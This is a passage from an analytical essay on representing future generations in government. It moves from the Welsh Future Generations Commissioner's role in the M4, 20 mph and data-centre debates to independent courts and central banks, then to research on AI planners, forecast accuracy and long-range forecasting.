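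The commissioner may still have influenced Drakeford. Her reports made it easier to argue that Wales had other good uses for the money, and the Act gave ministers a respectable reason to value a wetland more highly than the inspector did. But Friends of the Earth and other groups also opposed the road, its cost kept rising, and the government had declared a climate emergency only weeks earlier. Given these other pressures, nobody can say with much confidence what he would have done without a commissioner.

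The government championed the road and later cancelled it, both while the Act was in force, which is also awkward for the Act's admirers. Ministers could defend either decision, the road as a contribution to prosperity and its cancellation as a contribution to resilience.

### The road returns in 2026

After 2019, a commission of transport experts recommended new railway stations and better public transport instead of a motorway. In 2025, Labour, Plaid Cymru and the Liberal Democrats voted down a Conservative motion calling for a Newport bypass.

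Plaid Cymru, which supports Welsh independence, replaced Labour in government after the May 2026 election. Its leader, Rhun ap Iorwerth, had said in a campaign debate that he wanted a new road to relieve the tunnels, but a cheaper one than the black route. The party's manifesto did not mention the M4. As First Minister, he again opposed the black route and said he wanted a "road-based solution" alongside new stations, as Price reported in *Renewed calls for M4 relief road as FM pledges ‘roads based’ solution*. Thomas reported in *Gridlock fears after minister takes M4 relief road ‘off the table’* that the deputy transport minister, Mark Hooper, took the black route "off the table" in June. Hooper also told the Senedd that another external review would only delay a decision.

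On the morning of 6 October, Walker urged the government not to "take Wales backwards", citing that summer's extreme heat and wildfires (Price (2026), *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*). A few hours later, Hooper announced an 18-month study of road improvements around Newport (Nation.Cymru (2026), *Third Menai crossing plans revived as ministers announce study*). The black route remained ruled out, but the study could include a wider tunnel or even a different motorway south of the city, according to BBC reports quoted in Ames (2026), *In search of the least best solution*. That afternoon, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales (2026) responded that the government's transport plans must pass a "future generations test".

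Walker had no power to stop the study, and ministers went ahead with it against his advice. They have not yet chosen a road, so they have not overridden him on one.

Ames, a transport blogger, found that the engineering firm Arup had left tolls and other road charges out of the review it carried out before the study, because the government was not pursuing them. Charging drivers at busy times might reduce congestion without taking any land from the Gwent Levels. It would also be unpopular, and perhaps unfair to people who have no other way to get to work. But having excluded charges, Arup could not compare them with a new road. An AI adviser that worked only from the options ministers had approved would also miss such alternatives, however far ahead it looked.

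Labour then changed sides. Ken Skates, who was transport minister when Drakeford cancelled the road in 2019 and is now the party's Welsh leader, called for an amended version of the black route. He told the BBC that there was "no other option on the table", which Ames (2026) disputes in *Newport M4 congestion*. On 21 October his party tabled a Senedd motion describing the government's plans as "inadequate" (Groves (2026), *Welsh Labour criticised over calls for M4 relief road after axing plans*). The countryside charity CPRW replied that a road across the Levels would do irreparable damage. It also challenged Skates for changing his position since March, when he was still in government, according to Mansfield (2026) in *Countryside charity warns against reviving M4 relief road across Gwent Levels*.

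Much of the local anger is about a cheaper option, closing some of the junctions where city traffic joins the motorway. A Newport Labour petition against closures had more than 2,600 signatures by late August (Ames, 2026, *Petition calls for M4 junction closures to be taken off the table*). Councillors in neighbouring Caerphilly joined the opposition in October. In late November, Newport councillors warned of "carnage" and demanded a relief road instead (Thomas, 2026, *Councillors demand relief road instead of junction closure ‘carnage’*). The campaign group Transport Action Network Cymru opposes both the closures and a new motorway, which it expects to fill with extra traffic, according to a report reproduced in *A U-turn too far* (Black, 2026).

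None of this measures what most people in Wales want. Councillors speak for residents who would have to live with the diverted traffic, and people who dislike a proposal are more likely to sign a petition than people who are content with it. The election is weak evidence too, because voters were choosing a government rather than voting on the road. An adviser told to follow the public on the M4 would first have to decide whether "the public" meant people in Newport, the drivers who pass through it, or the whole of Wales.

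The study should finish around April 2028, after which the government intends to choose a scheme. In the meantime, it plans five years of smaller measures, such as junction improvements, faster work on two new stations and better bus links with Cardiff.

### The 20 mph speed limit

On 17 September 2023 Wales lowered the default speed limit on most streets in built-up areas from 30 to 20 miles per hour. Supporters say this fits the spirit of the Act, because safer streets should prevent injuries and encourage walking and cycling. More broadly, Walker writes in the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Report 2025 Exec Summary* (2025) that the Act has helped to drive "ambitious transport policies".

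The legal link between the commissioner and the speed limit change is weak. Ministers changed the limit through an order under road traffic law, and members of the Senedd approved it in July 2022 by 39 votes to 15. Labour had promised the change before the 2021 election. The commissioner supported lower speeds but had no part in the vote.

Most of the benefit also goes to people now alive. A child whom a slower car misses in 2024 is already alive, and so is the driver who arrives late. A mile takes two minutes at 30 mph and three at 20, and the government's own assessment put the net cost to the economy at about £4.5 billion over 30 years, largely because of such delays. People who accept that figure and those who reject it mostly disagree about how to add up many lost minutes and weigh them against a few lives, rather than about the discount rate.

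The public reaction was far larger than any reaction to the M4. An online petition to reverse the change collected nearly 470,000 signatures, a record for the Senedd and roughly one for every seven people in Wales. The petition was not a representative poll, but elected politicians could not dismiss it. In April 2024 Skates, who had just returned as transport minister, announced that councils would be able to restore 30 mph on more roads. New guidance followed in July, but the default stayed at 20 mph.

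In the first year after the change, police recorded over a quarter fewer casualties on 20 and 30 mph roads combined than in the year before. It makes sense to combine the two groups because thousands of streets moved from one to the other overnight. Some of the fall might have happened anyway, since casualties vary from year to year and have long been declining in Britain. Still, a drop this large in the year of the change suggests that the lower limit prevented a good number of injuries.

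Ministers and members of the Senedd overrode the petitioners at first, but within a year ministers revised the policy to meet some of the petitioners' demands. Voters knew whom to blame throughout. A policy meant to benefit people in 2076 would have been much more vulnerable to the same petition, because its supporters could not have pointed to a fall in injuries after twelve months.

### A pause on AI data centres

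In November 2026 Walker called for a pause on approving new AI data centres in Wales until national guidance and safeguards were in place, and asked for decisions to be in line with the Act (Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*).

Wales had 154 megawatts of data-centre capacity in 2024, more than anywhere else in Great Britain outside London, which had 1,048. Developers plan many more sites, and Wales has two AI Growth Zones, areas that the UK Government has chosen for AI infrastructure (Senedd Research, *Data centres in Wales*, 2026). Opponents worry about electricity, water and heat. Friends of the Earth's *Demand a pause on data centres in Wales* (2026), a petition page that predates Walker's call, says that some councils have approved applications without fully considering the effects on people, wildlife and the climate.

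CPRW backed the commissioner in early December. Shipton (2026), in *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales*, reports that the proposed pause on new data centres would last until officials could fully assess the sites' combined environmental impact. This is a sensible request, because a council that considers data centres one at a time may find each acceptable and still end up with more than the region's rivers and power lines can support.

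In September, more than two months before Walker spoke, the UK's Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, rejected a similar proposal from a Labour MP. He said that he understood the concerns but "won't go as far as a moratorium", and that data centres could be a "magnet" for investment (James (2026), in *Burnham rejects call from Labour MP for moratorium on data centres*). The Welsh Government controls planning policy in Wales and could introduce its own pause. Campaigners were still asking for one on 4 December, so it had presumably not introduced one by then.

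A pause fits the idea that people alive today should protect later people's choices, because ministers can end a pause in a day, while a large data centre and its power connections may last for decades. But a pause hurts the people who would have had the jobs, and some investors may go elsewhere and not come back. Walker can ask ministers to accept these losses, but he can't impose them. Ministers should probably be especially wary of an AI adviser's view on this question, since the companies that build such systems need the data centres.

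### Has the Act changed what public bodies do?

The most favourable assessments come from the commissioner's own office. Its annual report for 2025–26 says the year showed "this legislation works". Walker also credits the Act with contributing to a new school curriculum and a United Nations declaration. An official whose job is to promote the Act has an obvious reason to think well of it. These claims also include no estimate of what would have happened otherwise, and Wales might well have reformed its curriculum without a commissioner.

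The annual report opens with a foreword by "Ameerah", an imaginary ten-year-old who writes from 2050 to thank today's Wales for clean air and difficult decisions. In similar Japanese exercises, residents speak as citizens of 2060 and can say things the organisers don't expect. The commissioner's office wrote Ameerah's words, and a real child of 2050 might have preferred lower public debt or a faster road to Cardiff.

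Before the 2026 election, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales also acknowledged in *Future generations don't have a vote* that progress was "slow and uneven". In his 2025 report, he asked the next government to review the Act and hold a public dialogue on what kind of country people want for future generations. His admission of slow progress deserves more weight than the praise because it reflects poorly on the office, although a call for faster progress is also a call for a stronger Act.

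Outside findings are less favourable. In 2025 Audit Wales, the public spending watchdog, concluded that the Act was "not driving the system-wide change that was intended". The auditors saw good examples, but also cases in which public bodies had given the Act little or no explicit consideration, and they singled out the health system, as BBC News reports in *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner*. This is the best available evidence on the Act as a whole because the auditors examine the public bodies directly rather than relying on the Act's reputation.

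The Senedd's Public Accounts Committee had come to a similar view in 2021, finding that short-term funding and a complicated set of overlapping local partnerships made it hard for public bodies to plan as the Act intended. A council that learns its budget a few months before the year begins will struggle to plan for 2050, whatever its legal duties.

Prevention is one of the Act's five ways of working, but the duty has evidently not been strong enough to protect it from the demand for immediate treatment. The National Health Service takes 49% of the Welsh Government's budget, up from 34% before 1999, and almost none of the money goes to work that would reduce illness a generation from now, according to Emerging Europe. Other ageing countries also spend a growing share on health, so the rise doesn't prove that the Act has failed.

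The commissioner has probably influenced what officials discuss more than what they spend. Public bodies and others send the office around 800 requests for advice a year, which suggests that many of them take the Act seriously or at least want to appear to. An AI adviser could answer every request and check every published decision for a mention of future generations. That would address the auditors' complaint about explicit consideration, but perhaps only formally, since a council could have another AI system add the mention without considering future generations itself.

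Walker has also tried to influence politicians earlier in the process. He told a Senedd committee that his 2025 report was partly meant to shape party manifestos before the election (*Y Pwyllgor Cydraddoldeb a Chyfiawnder Cymdeithasol*). Some members of Israel's parliament would have regarded this as interference. The Welsh parties remained free to ignore him, and they largely did so on the M4.

He also wants the Senedd to set up a Committee for the Future like Finland's. Its members could question ministers about the 18-month road study or the data centres and, unlike the commissioner, they could vote in the Senedd.

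## Courts and central banks that can bind a majority

Welsh ministers can listen to their commissioner and carry on with a road study anyway. They could not ignore an AI system that acts for the government in the same way, because its decisions would take effect unless somebody stopped them. Such a system is more like a constitutional court, which can strike down laws, or an independent central bank, which sets interest rates without asking voters or ministers.

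### Germany's climate ruling

In December 2019 Germany adopted a Climate Change Act that required the country to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 55% from 1990 levels by 2030. The Act set yearly limits up to 2030 and left the government to set later ones by decree in 2025. Several people, some of them very young and some living in Bangladesh and Nepal, complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. In March 2021 the court ruled partly in their favour.

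The Federal Constitutional Court rejected much of the complaint. According to its *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), the state must protect life and property from climate change, but parliament has a good deal of leeway in how it does so. The court also let the 55% target stand. One estimate suggested that by 2030 the permitted emissions would use up most of Germany's carbon budget, the total it could still emit under the Paris climate agreement. The judges thought such estimates too uncertain to justify ruling against the law.

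The complainants won on the ground that the law threatened their future freedom. The court reads the German constitution as requiring the country to become climate neutral eventually, and almost everything people do still causes emissions. The more emissions the law allows now, the more the state will have to restrict what people do later.

Suppose a country can emit 100 more units in total and now emits 10 a year. If it cuts steadily to 6 a year over ten years, it uses 80 units. To stay within the remaining 20, it must then cut steadily from 6 to zero in less than seven years. If it cuts to 4 a year over the first ten years instead, it has 30 units left and 15 years to reach zero. The court held that one generation must not use most of the budget while making fairly mild cuts if that would leave the next generation to make drastic ones.

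The court gave parliament until the end of 2022 to specify how emissions would fall after 2030, but did not choose the numbers itself. The Ecologic Institute notes that the case was about whether the Act violated fundamental rights, not about German climate policy in general. The court's reasoning is close to Thompson's principle of keeping later citizens' choices open.

The ruling's benefit to people not yet born is less clear. A complainant who was 15 in 2021 will be 24 in 2030, so the future freedom at stake was partly that of people already alive. The court said the state can also have a duty to protect future generations, but called this duty "objective", meaning that no individual can claim it as a personal right. It also refused to hear two environmental associations that came forward as "advocates of nature". The flood victims of 2076 may benefit from the ruling, but they had no representative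 of their own in the case.

Parliament went further than the court had asked. By the end of June 2021 it had raised the 2030 target to 65%, added a target of 88% for 2040 and moved the deadline for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. A general election was due that September, which may explain the speed. In 2024 parliament kept these targets but relaxed their enforcement. The original Act required a quick plan whenever a sector such as transport missed its yearly limit. Now the government has to act only if projections show for two years in a row that the country as a whole will emit too much.

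In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights went further than the German judges. It found that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life by failing to set adequate climate rules, including a limit on its remaining emissions. It also let an association of older women bring the case. That June both chambers of the Swiss parliament declared that the country had already done enough. A court's ruling can legally bind a majority, but the court still depends on that majority to pass new laws.

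The German parliament may have cooperated partly because it had set the goal itself. It had based the Act on the Paris temperature limit, and the court judged the Act against that limit.

### Why a patient government can still go wrong

Central banks are independent for a different reason. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, the economists Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that a government can know exactly what its policies will do, care about the whole future and still do worse than if it had followed a fixed rule. This happens because people act on what they expect the government to do later.

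One of their examples is about a flood plain. Suppose developers would gain 40 million by building on an empty marsh beside the coastal city rather than inland. Floods would do 150 million of damage to the new homes, in present value, and protecting them would cost 100 million. Once the homes are there, it makes sense for the city to spend 100 million to prevent 150 million of damage, and the developers know this. So they build, and the city and the developers together end up 60 million worse off. Announcing in advance that the city will never protect the marsh doesn't help, because nobody believes it, but a law against building there would work.

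Kydland and Prescott point out that the bad result is "not due to myopia". A longer time horizon could even make it worse, since a planner that gives more weight to later floods is more certain to protect the homes. An AI planner that picks the best action each day, given that day's situation, would produce the same bad result however much weight it gave the future.

The reversals that Jackson and Yariv studied came from residents with different discount rates. The problem Kydland and Prescott identified arises even if all households are identical, as Stokey (2003) emphasises in *“Rules vs. Discretion” After Twenty-Five Years*. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* describes a different, older case for rules, which is that officials have imperfect information, so their attempts to steady the economy may destabilise it. Better AI forecasts would weaken the older argument but not Kydland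 and Prescott's.

Their main example is inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its normal level only when inflation is higher than people expected:

unemployment = normal unemployment + λ × (expected inflation − actual inflation)

Suppose normal unemployment is 5% and λ is 0.5, so each point of surprise inflation lowers unemployment by half a point. Suppose the public measures harm as the square of inflation plus 16 times unemployment.

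| Inflation people expect | Inflation the bank delivers | Unemployment | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5% | 80 |
| 0% | 4% | 3% | 64 |
| 4% | 4% | 5% | 96 |
| 4% | 0% | 7% | 112 |

If people expect no inflation, the bank does best by surprising them with 4%. But people can work this out, so they expect 4% and build it into wages and prices. The bank then has to deliver 4% inflation or push unemployment up to 7%. The country ends up with the same unemployment as before but more inflation, which raises the harm from 80 to 96.

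### A banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does

Rogoff (1985) argued in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* that society can gain by appointing a central banker who doesn't share its goals. If the banker in the example minds inflation four times as much as the public does, the banker's best choice is 1% inflation. People expect 1% and get it, unemployment stays at 5%, and the harm by the public's measure falls from 96 to 81.

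In Rogoff's model, the best banker puts a large but limited extra weight on inflation. The arithmetic above would, on its own, favor a banker who cared about nothing else, but the model also includes supply shocks, such as a jump in the price of oil, which can raise prices and threaten jobs at the same time. A banker who cared only about inflation would fight the price rise and let employment swing too much.

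Rogoff's argument sometimes supports using an AI system that is more patient than the voters. If residents want a maintenance fund for the sea wall but know that a future council will spend it on something else, they might be glad to hand the fund to a system that gives more weight to 2076 than they do. They would be better off by their own measure, as the public is in Rogoff's model. But if residents really do discount the future at 3% a year, a system with a δ of zero replaces their goal with a different one, which Rogoff's argument does not support.

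### The evidence on independence

In 1993 the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Those with more independent central banks had lower inflation, and their growth and unemployment were no worse on average, roughly as the theory predicts.

Sixteen countries is a small sample, though, and something else may have caused both independence and low inflation. Germans remembered the hyperinflation of the 1920s and might have punished any government that let prices soar, whoever controlled the central bank. The economist Adam Posen made a similar argument about countries with financial sectors that strongly opposed inflation. In poorer countries, legal independence hardly predicted inflation, perhaps because governments ignored the law. British inflation had fallen before the Bank of England gained control of interest rates in 1997.

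In more recent work, the economist Carola Binder estimates that about a tenth of central banks face political pressure on average, and that this pressure is associated with higher and more persistent inflation. Some of the causation may run the other way, since a bank that raises interest rates to fight inflation is likely to annoy politicians. Independence probably helps, but how much is uncertain, and it doesn't guarantee low inflation. American inflation passed 9% in 2022 under an independent Federal Reserve.

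### Pressure on the Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve's governors serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 President Trump tried to fire one of them, Lisa Cook, over alleged false statements on mortgage documents, which she denies. No president had tried to fire a governor before.

On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four in *Trump v. Cook* to let Cook stay in office while the case continues. It ruled on the narrow ground that Trump had not properly explained the evidence or given her a chance to respond. But the majority also wanted a "substantial threshold" for cause. It reasoned that if any alleged misstep were enough to remove a governor, governors would have that in mind when they voted.

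On the same day, the court ruled that presidents may fire the heads of other independent agencies at will (Fortune, 2026). The majority in Cook's case relied heavily on the long American history of independent central banks. A new AI system has no such history, so the court might strike down a law protecting one from the president.

The ruling did not end the dispute. Brookings noted that Trump could try again to fire Cook if he gave her the evidence and a chance to respond, and by August he was trying again (Tucker and Wiseman, *Trump tries again to fire Fed governor Lisa Cook*, 2026). In October he set up a White House committee to investigate her. Her lawyers called it "demonstrably biased" (PBS News, *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up*, 2026), and one of them said Cook would not take part in the hearing without changes (CBS News, *Fed's Lisa Cook won't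 participate in White House hearing without changes*). A committee member said the hearing had moved to December (The Dispute Index, *White House committee on firing Fed Governor Lisa Cook*, 2026).

Meanwhile, the bank has kept making decisions Trump dislikes. In July he said he wanted lower interest rates but would defer to Kevin Warsh, the chairman he had chosen (Halaschak, 2026, *Trump says he will defer to Warsh on rate hike*). In September Warsh and his colleagues raised rates, and Trump blamed "a very hostile board", according to Raw Story's *Trump forces hand-picked Fed chief into brawl* (2026). This is fairly good evidence that the protection still works, although nobody can see how the threat of dismissal affects a governor's vote.

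Warsh told members of Congress in July, "Our independence came from you" (IANS's *I'd continue to do my job* (2026)). Congress can take that independence back by passing a law, and American politicians have lawfully ended central banks before. The charter of the First Bank of the United States expired in 1811, and President Jackson vetoed an extension for the Second Bank in 1832. Letting the first charter expire seems to have been a mistake, since severe financial instability followed the War of 1812 and Congress chartered a new bank in 1816. But elected politicians made that decision openly and could correct it, which is very different from a president removing governors one at a time until the board votes as he wants.

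### Would "long-run welfare" meet the same conditions?

Majorities have tolerated such courts and central banks under fairly specific conditions. The table compares the German court's climate ruling and the Federal Reserve with a hypothetical AI system whose legal task is to "promote long-run welfare".

| Condition | German court | Federal Reserve | AI system for long-run welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
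| Elected bodies set the goal | The constitution, and the Paris limit that parliament adopted | Stable prices and high employment, set by Congress | Only in words |
| People can measure the result | Whether the law plans for the years after 2030 | Monthly inflation and employment figures | Mostly not for decades |
| The body publishes its reasons | A written judgment | Votes, minutes and forecasts | Possible |
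| Elected bodies can lawfully take the power back | Two-thirds of both chambers can amend the constitution | Congress can change the law | Possible, but finished projects remain |

Parliament could write "long-run welfare" into a law, but that would not settle whether the system should build the sea wall. The answer depends partly on how much less a given sum is worth to richer people, so one system could build the wall and another refuse, with both claiming to follow the law. American central bankers have some of this freedom too, because Congress never said how much inflation counts as stable prices. In Britain, however, the finance minister sets the inflation target and the Bank of England chooses how to reach it. An elected body could similarly set δ, η and the treatment of people not yet born, and leave the calculation to the system.

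An AI adviser's long-term performance is harder to measure than a central bank's. Interest rates take a year or two to affect inflation, so a central bank publishes forecasts that the public can soon check. In 50 years people could check 25 two-year forecasts, but only one forecast of a storm in 2076. Even that check would prove little, because a sea wall can be worth building as insurance even if no storm comes. Engineers could check the adviser's sea-level forecasts every year, but accurate forecasts don't show that it has correctly weighed the interests of taxpayers against those of their grandchildren. The welfare of future generations also covers very different problems. Tasaki and Kameyama (2024), in *Considering Future Generations in Democratic Governance*, note that it is unclear whether an institution designed for climate change could also deal with a government debt crisis.

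Parliament's power to switch off an AI system is worth less if the system's decisions are hard to undo. A central bank can reverse an interest rate change at its next meeting, though not the harm already done. If an AI system has spent 100 million on a sea wall, a new parliament can dismiss the system but won't get the money back. Parliament could give the system a charter that expires, like that of the First Bank of the United States, and require a vote before any large contract, so that the system would go back to advising on decisions like the sea wall.

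Narrower tasks come much closer to meeting the conditions. The city could let voters decide whether to build the wall and give an AI system control only of the maintenance fund. The council would set the wall's height and strength, engineers would inspect it every year, and the system would publish each payment. The council could end the arrangement by a public vote after a year's notice. This might also win over residents who oppose the wall only because they expect the council to neglect it. Human trustees could run such a fund too, and for most cities they would be safer until an AI system has a record of doing it well.

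## How far ahead an AI planner can be trusted to look

An AI system that runs a maintenance fund has to predict little more than next year's repairs, but one that decides whether to build the sea wall has to predict what the wall will do in 2076. Giving weight to the distant future does little good if that prediction is wrong. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, worked out mathematically how accurate such a system's forecasts would need to be.

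### A government that maximises welfare

In their model, society moves from one state to another in steps, which we can take to be years, and an AI planner chooses an action at each step. A state includes everything relevant, such as the height of the sea and the level of taxes. Each citizen has a number for how satisfied they would be in each state, and the planner combines these numbers into one welfare score. An AI government is aligned if it always acts to maximise the expected value of

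welfare in year 1 + γ × welfare in year 2 + γ² × welfare in year 3 + …

There are several ways to combine the citizens' scores. If two citizens score a state 4 and 9, its welfare could be their average, 6.5, or the lower score, 4. The planner estimates welfare by asking a random sample of citizens, which works better for the average than for the lowest score. If it asks 1,000 of the coastal city's 500,000 taxpayers, it has a 99.8% chance of missing the one who is worst off.

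Berdoz and Wattenhofer assume that the citizens and their preferences never change, because the planner's goal would otherwise be ill-defined. This leaves out future generations, since nobody in the model is born or dies. The planner in effect judges a flood in 2076 by how satisfied today's residents would be in the flooded city. A higher γ gives their views of 2076 more weight, but it doesn't add the views of the people who will live in the city then.

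### Why patience requires better forecasts

The planner relies on a world model, which estimates how likely each possible next state is after each action. Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that a planner can get within a chosen tolerance, ε, of the best achievable welfare if the world model's error stays below

ε²(1 − γ)⁴ ÷ 8R²

R is the gap between the best and worst possible totals of discounted welfare. The error is how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it must stay below the limit for every action in every state.

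R also depends on γ. The weights on all future years add up to 1 ÷ (1 − γ), which is about 33 when γ is 0.97 and 100 when it is 0.99. If U is the gap between the best and worst welfare in a single year, then R = U ÷ (1 − γ), and the limit becomes

ε²(1 − γ)⁶ ÷ 8U²

Raising γ from 0.97 to 0.99 makes 1 − γ three times smaller, so for a fixed tolerance ε the limit becomes 3⁶ = 729 times tighter. Letting ε grow in proportion to R may be fairer, since a more patient planner has more welfare at stake. The limit then becomes 3⁴ = 81 times tighter.

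| γ | Weight on year 50 | Weight on year 100 | Permitted error, fixed tolerance (0.97 = 1) | Permitted error, proportional tolerance (0.97 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 1/729 | 1/81 |
| 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1/729,000,000 | 1/810,000 |

A γ of 0.97 corresponds roughly to Britain's new discount rate of 3%. A planner that counted all generations equally and allowed for a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction would use a γ of 0.999.

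Even the loosest of these limits requires far more accuracy than any forecast about a whole society achieves. Suppose the planner is allowed to fall short of the best result by a tenth of R, and some event has a true probability of 50%. The world model's estimate of that probability can then be off by only about 0.002 percentage points with a γ of 0.97, and by 0.00025 points with a γ of 0.99.

A patient planner that fails this condition may still choose well, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The proof covers cases where errors do as much damage as possible, and many real decisions are easier. If a wall would prevent fifty times its cost in damage, a planner with a crude model would probably still choose to build it. But Berdoz and Wattenhofer describe their results as poor when γ is close to 1, and they expect them to be hard to improve because the problem lies in foreseeing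 the future. Nobody can measure the world model's error exactly, since that would require knowing the true probabilities.

A designer could make the guarantee easier to obtain by lowering γ, but this would give the people of 2076 less weight. By Parfit's reasoning, poor forecasts don't justify that, though they are a reason to show more uncertainty or to limit what the planner may do.

### Ruling out the worst decisions

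Berdoz and Wattenhofer doubt that anyone can build such an accurate world model for most real decisions, so they also propose a weaker standard. They call a planner "safe" if, with high probability, it avoids actions that lead to a destructive state. A state is destructive if even the best later decisions could not be expected to reach some minimum of long-run welfare. Selling the only land where a sea wall could stand might be such an action, but choosing the second-best design for the wall would not be.

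The method works with any AI system, including one built on a language model. Somebody must first choose a minimum level of long-run welfare. A safeguard then estimates the long-run welfare that could follow each action, and blocks the action unless the estimate exceeds the minimum by a margin. The margin is larger when the world model is worse. If every action fails this test, the system stops.

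The margin can easily become too large for any action to pass. Under Berdoz and Wattenhofer's formula, this happens if γ is 0.97 and the world model puts even one 50% chance at 52%, even with unlimited computing power and the lowest possible minimum. With a γ of 0.99, an error of half a percentage point is enough. They acknowledge that a poor world model would leave the system refusing to do anything. In a city with a rising sea, doing nothing is a decision not to build the wall.

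### Planners trained on votes and on a shared pool

Other researchers have trained planners on simulated people. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an AI planner to win votes from neural networks that imitated earlier players of a four-person game. In each round, the players received coins, and in most groups one player received more than the other three. They chose how many coins to put into a common fund, which grew by 60%, and a planner divided the proceeds. Each group played ten rounds under the AI planner and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to use in a final paid session.

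The AI planner won 66% of the votes against equal shares and 61% against a rule that paid people in proportion to what they put in. It won 54.5% against its strongest rival, a rule that paid people according to the share of their own money they had contributed, though the two roughly tied in the most unequal groups. The planner also won 62% against human referees who had about an hour of training and earned £2 for every vote they won.

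A second planner, trained on simulated players who were perfectly rational, favoured the three poorer players. The richer player soon stopped contributing, everyone lost out, and 57% of people preferred the original planner, so its success did not come simply from favouring poorer players. Koster and colleagues still warn that training on votes could let a majority neglect a minority, and say their results don't support government by AI. People not yet born are an extreme case of such a minority. Nothing in the game carried over to later groups, so the planner never had to choose between its voters and their successors.

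In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) gave a planner the longer-term goal of maximising the total that four players kept over 40 rounds, without discounting. The players depended on a pool of up to 200 units. In each round the planner divided units among them, and they decided how much to keep and how much to return. Whatever they returned grew by 40%, but the pool could not recover once it was empty.

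Simple rules did badly. When everyone received equal shares, people kept too much, and only 5% of games reached the end with all four players still active. When shares depended on what people had returned in the previous round, anyone who returned nothing received nothing from then on. Under that rule, 60% of games reached the end, but never with all four players still active.

Under the AI planner, 65% of games lasted, and in just over half of those all four players were still active. Players kept about 150% more in total than under the best simple rule, and the results were less unequal. The planner shared more equally when the pool was full. When someone returned too little, it usually cut them off for one to five rounds and then made a generous offer to bring them back.

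The researchers turned this behaviour into a rule they could explain to players. The rule rewards contributors until the pool is nearly full, then shares almost equally. In a final comparison, an improved AI planner produced slightly more for the players, but they clearly preferred the simpler rule and judged it fairer. The preference may partly reflect the instructions, which explained how the rule worked but told players only the AI planner's goal. Still, the result is encouraging for an AI adviser that finds a policy and lets officials explain and adopt it.

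If residents voted on the sea wall according to their own costs, a planner trained on votes would probably reject it. A planner trained like the one in 2025 would build it only if its 40 rounds reached 2076 and its players included the people living there then. The researchers gave no value to anything left in the pool after round 40, and the players who held back were the same ones who benefited. But in the earlier pool game by Hauser and colleagues, people held back for strangers who came after them.

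Both planners also had an advantage that no government will have, which was data from many plays of the same game. The researchers trained the 2025 planner's simulated players on 537 real games, and the simulated players predicted new players' behaviour very well, even under a rule absent from the training games. A city planning for 2076 cannot run the decades until then several hundred times to collect similar data. Newer work does make the games more realistic. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) studies whether a planner can sustain cooperation when people share many small, overlapping pools, as neighbouring towns might.

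### Political forecasts for 25 years

There is little direct evidence on how well anyone forecasts decades ahead. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, points out that old long-range forecasts are often too vague to score, and that the data needed to check the precise ones may no longer exist.

In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts that Tetlock had collected from a total of 47 forecasters in 1988 and 1997. Both groups forecast which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the 1997 group also forecast which countries' borders would change. The table shows their Brier scores, which average the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Zero is perfect, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The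 "average rate" columns show the score for giving every country the same probability, set with hindsight to how often such changes happened.

| Years ahead | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: average rate | Borders: specialists | Borders: others | Borders: average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
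| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Nuclear specialists still forecast well 25 years ahead, giving an average 72% chance to the countries that did go nuclear and 9% to those that didn't. Specialists on borders did no better than other forecasters, and errors on borders grew about two and a half times as fast as those on nuclear weapons. If the border errors kept growing at the same pace, soon after year 50 the forecasts would be no better than always saying 50%. For a forecast made in 2026, that is when the storm arrives.

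Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they had few forecasters, who spent about a minute on each country, and that they deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give people a chance of forecasting well. Sceptics think small accidents change the course of history so often that nobody can forecast this far ahead. The nuclear results count against the strongest version of that view, but the border results are roughly what a sceptic would expect.

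Forecasters can also have a good record despite misjudging the risk of a catastrophe. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave an 11% chance of someone using nuclear weapons in combat within 25 years, compared with 18% from the others. No one did, so the specialists scored better. They would have scored worse if someone had, and we can't tell from one outcome which group had the better estimate.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored people who in 2022 had forecast long-term risks, using 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Subject experts and superforecasters, people with proven forecasting records, did about equally well overall, so the scores give little reason to prefer either group's forecasts where they disagree about 2100.

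An AI adviser could at least help calculate how risks add up over time. Tetlock's forecasters usually raised their probabilities too little as the period got longer. A flood with a 1% chance each year has about a 40% chance of happening within 50 years (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), assuming the yearly chance stays the same and the years are independent.

### How well AI systems forecast

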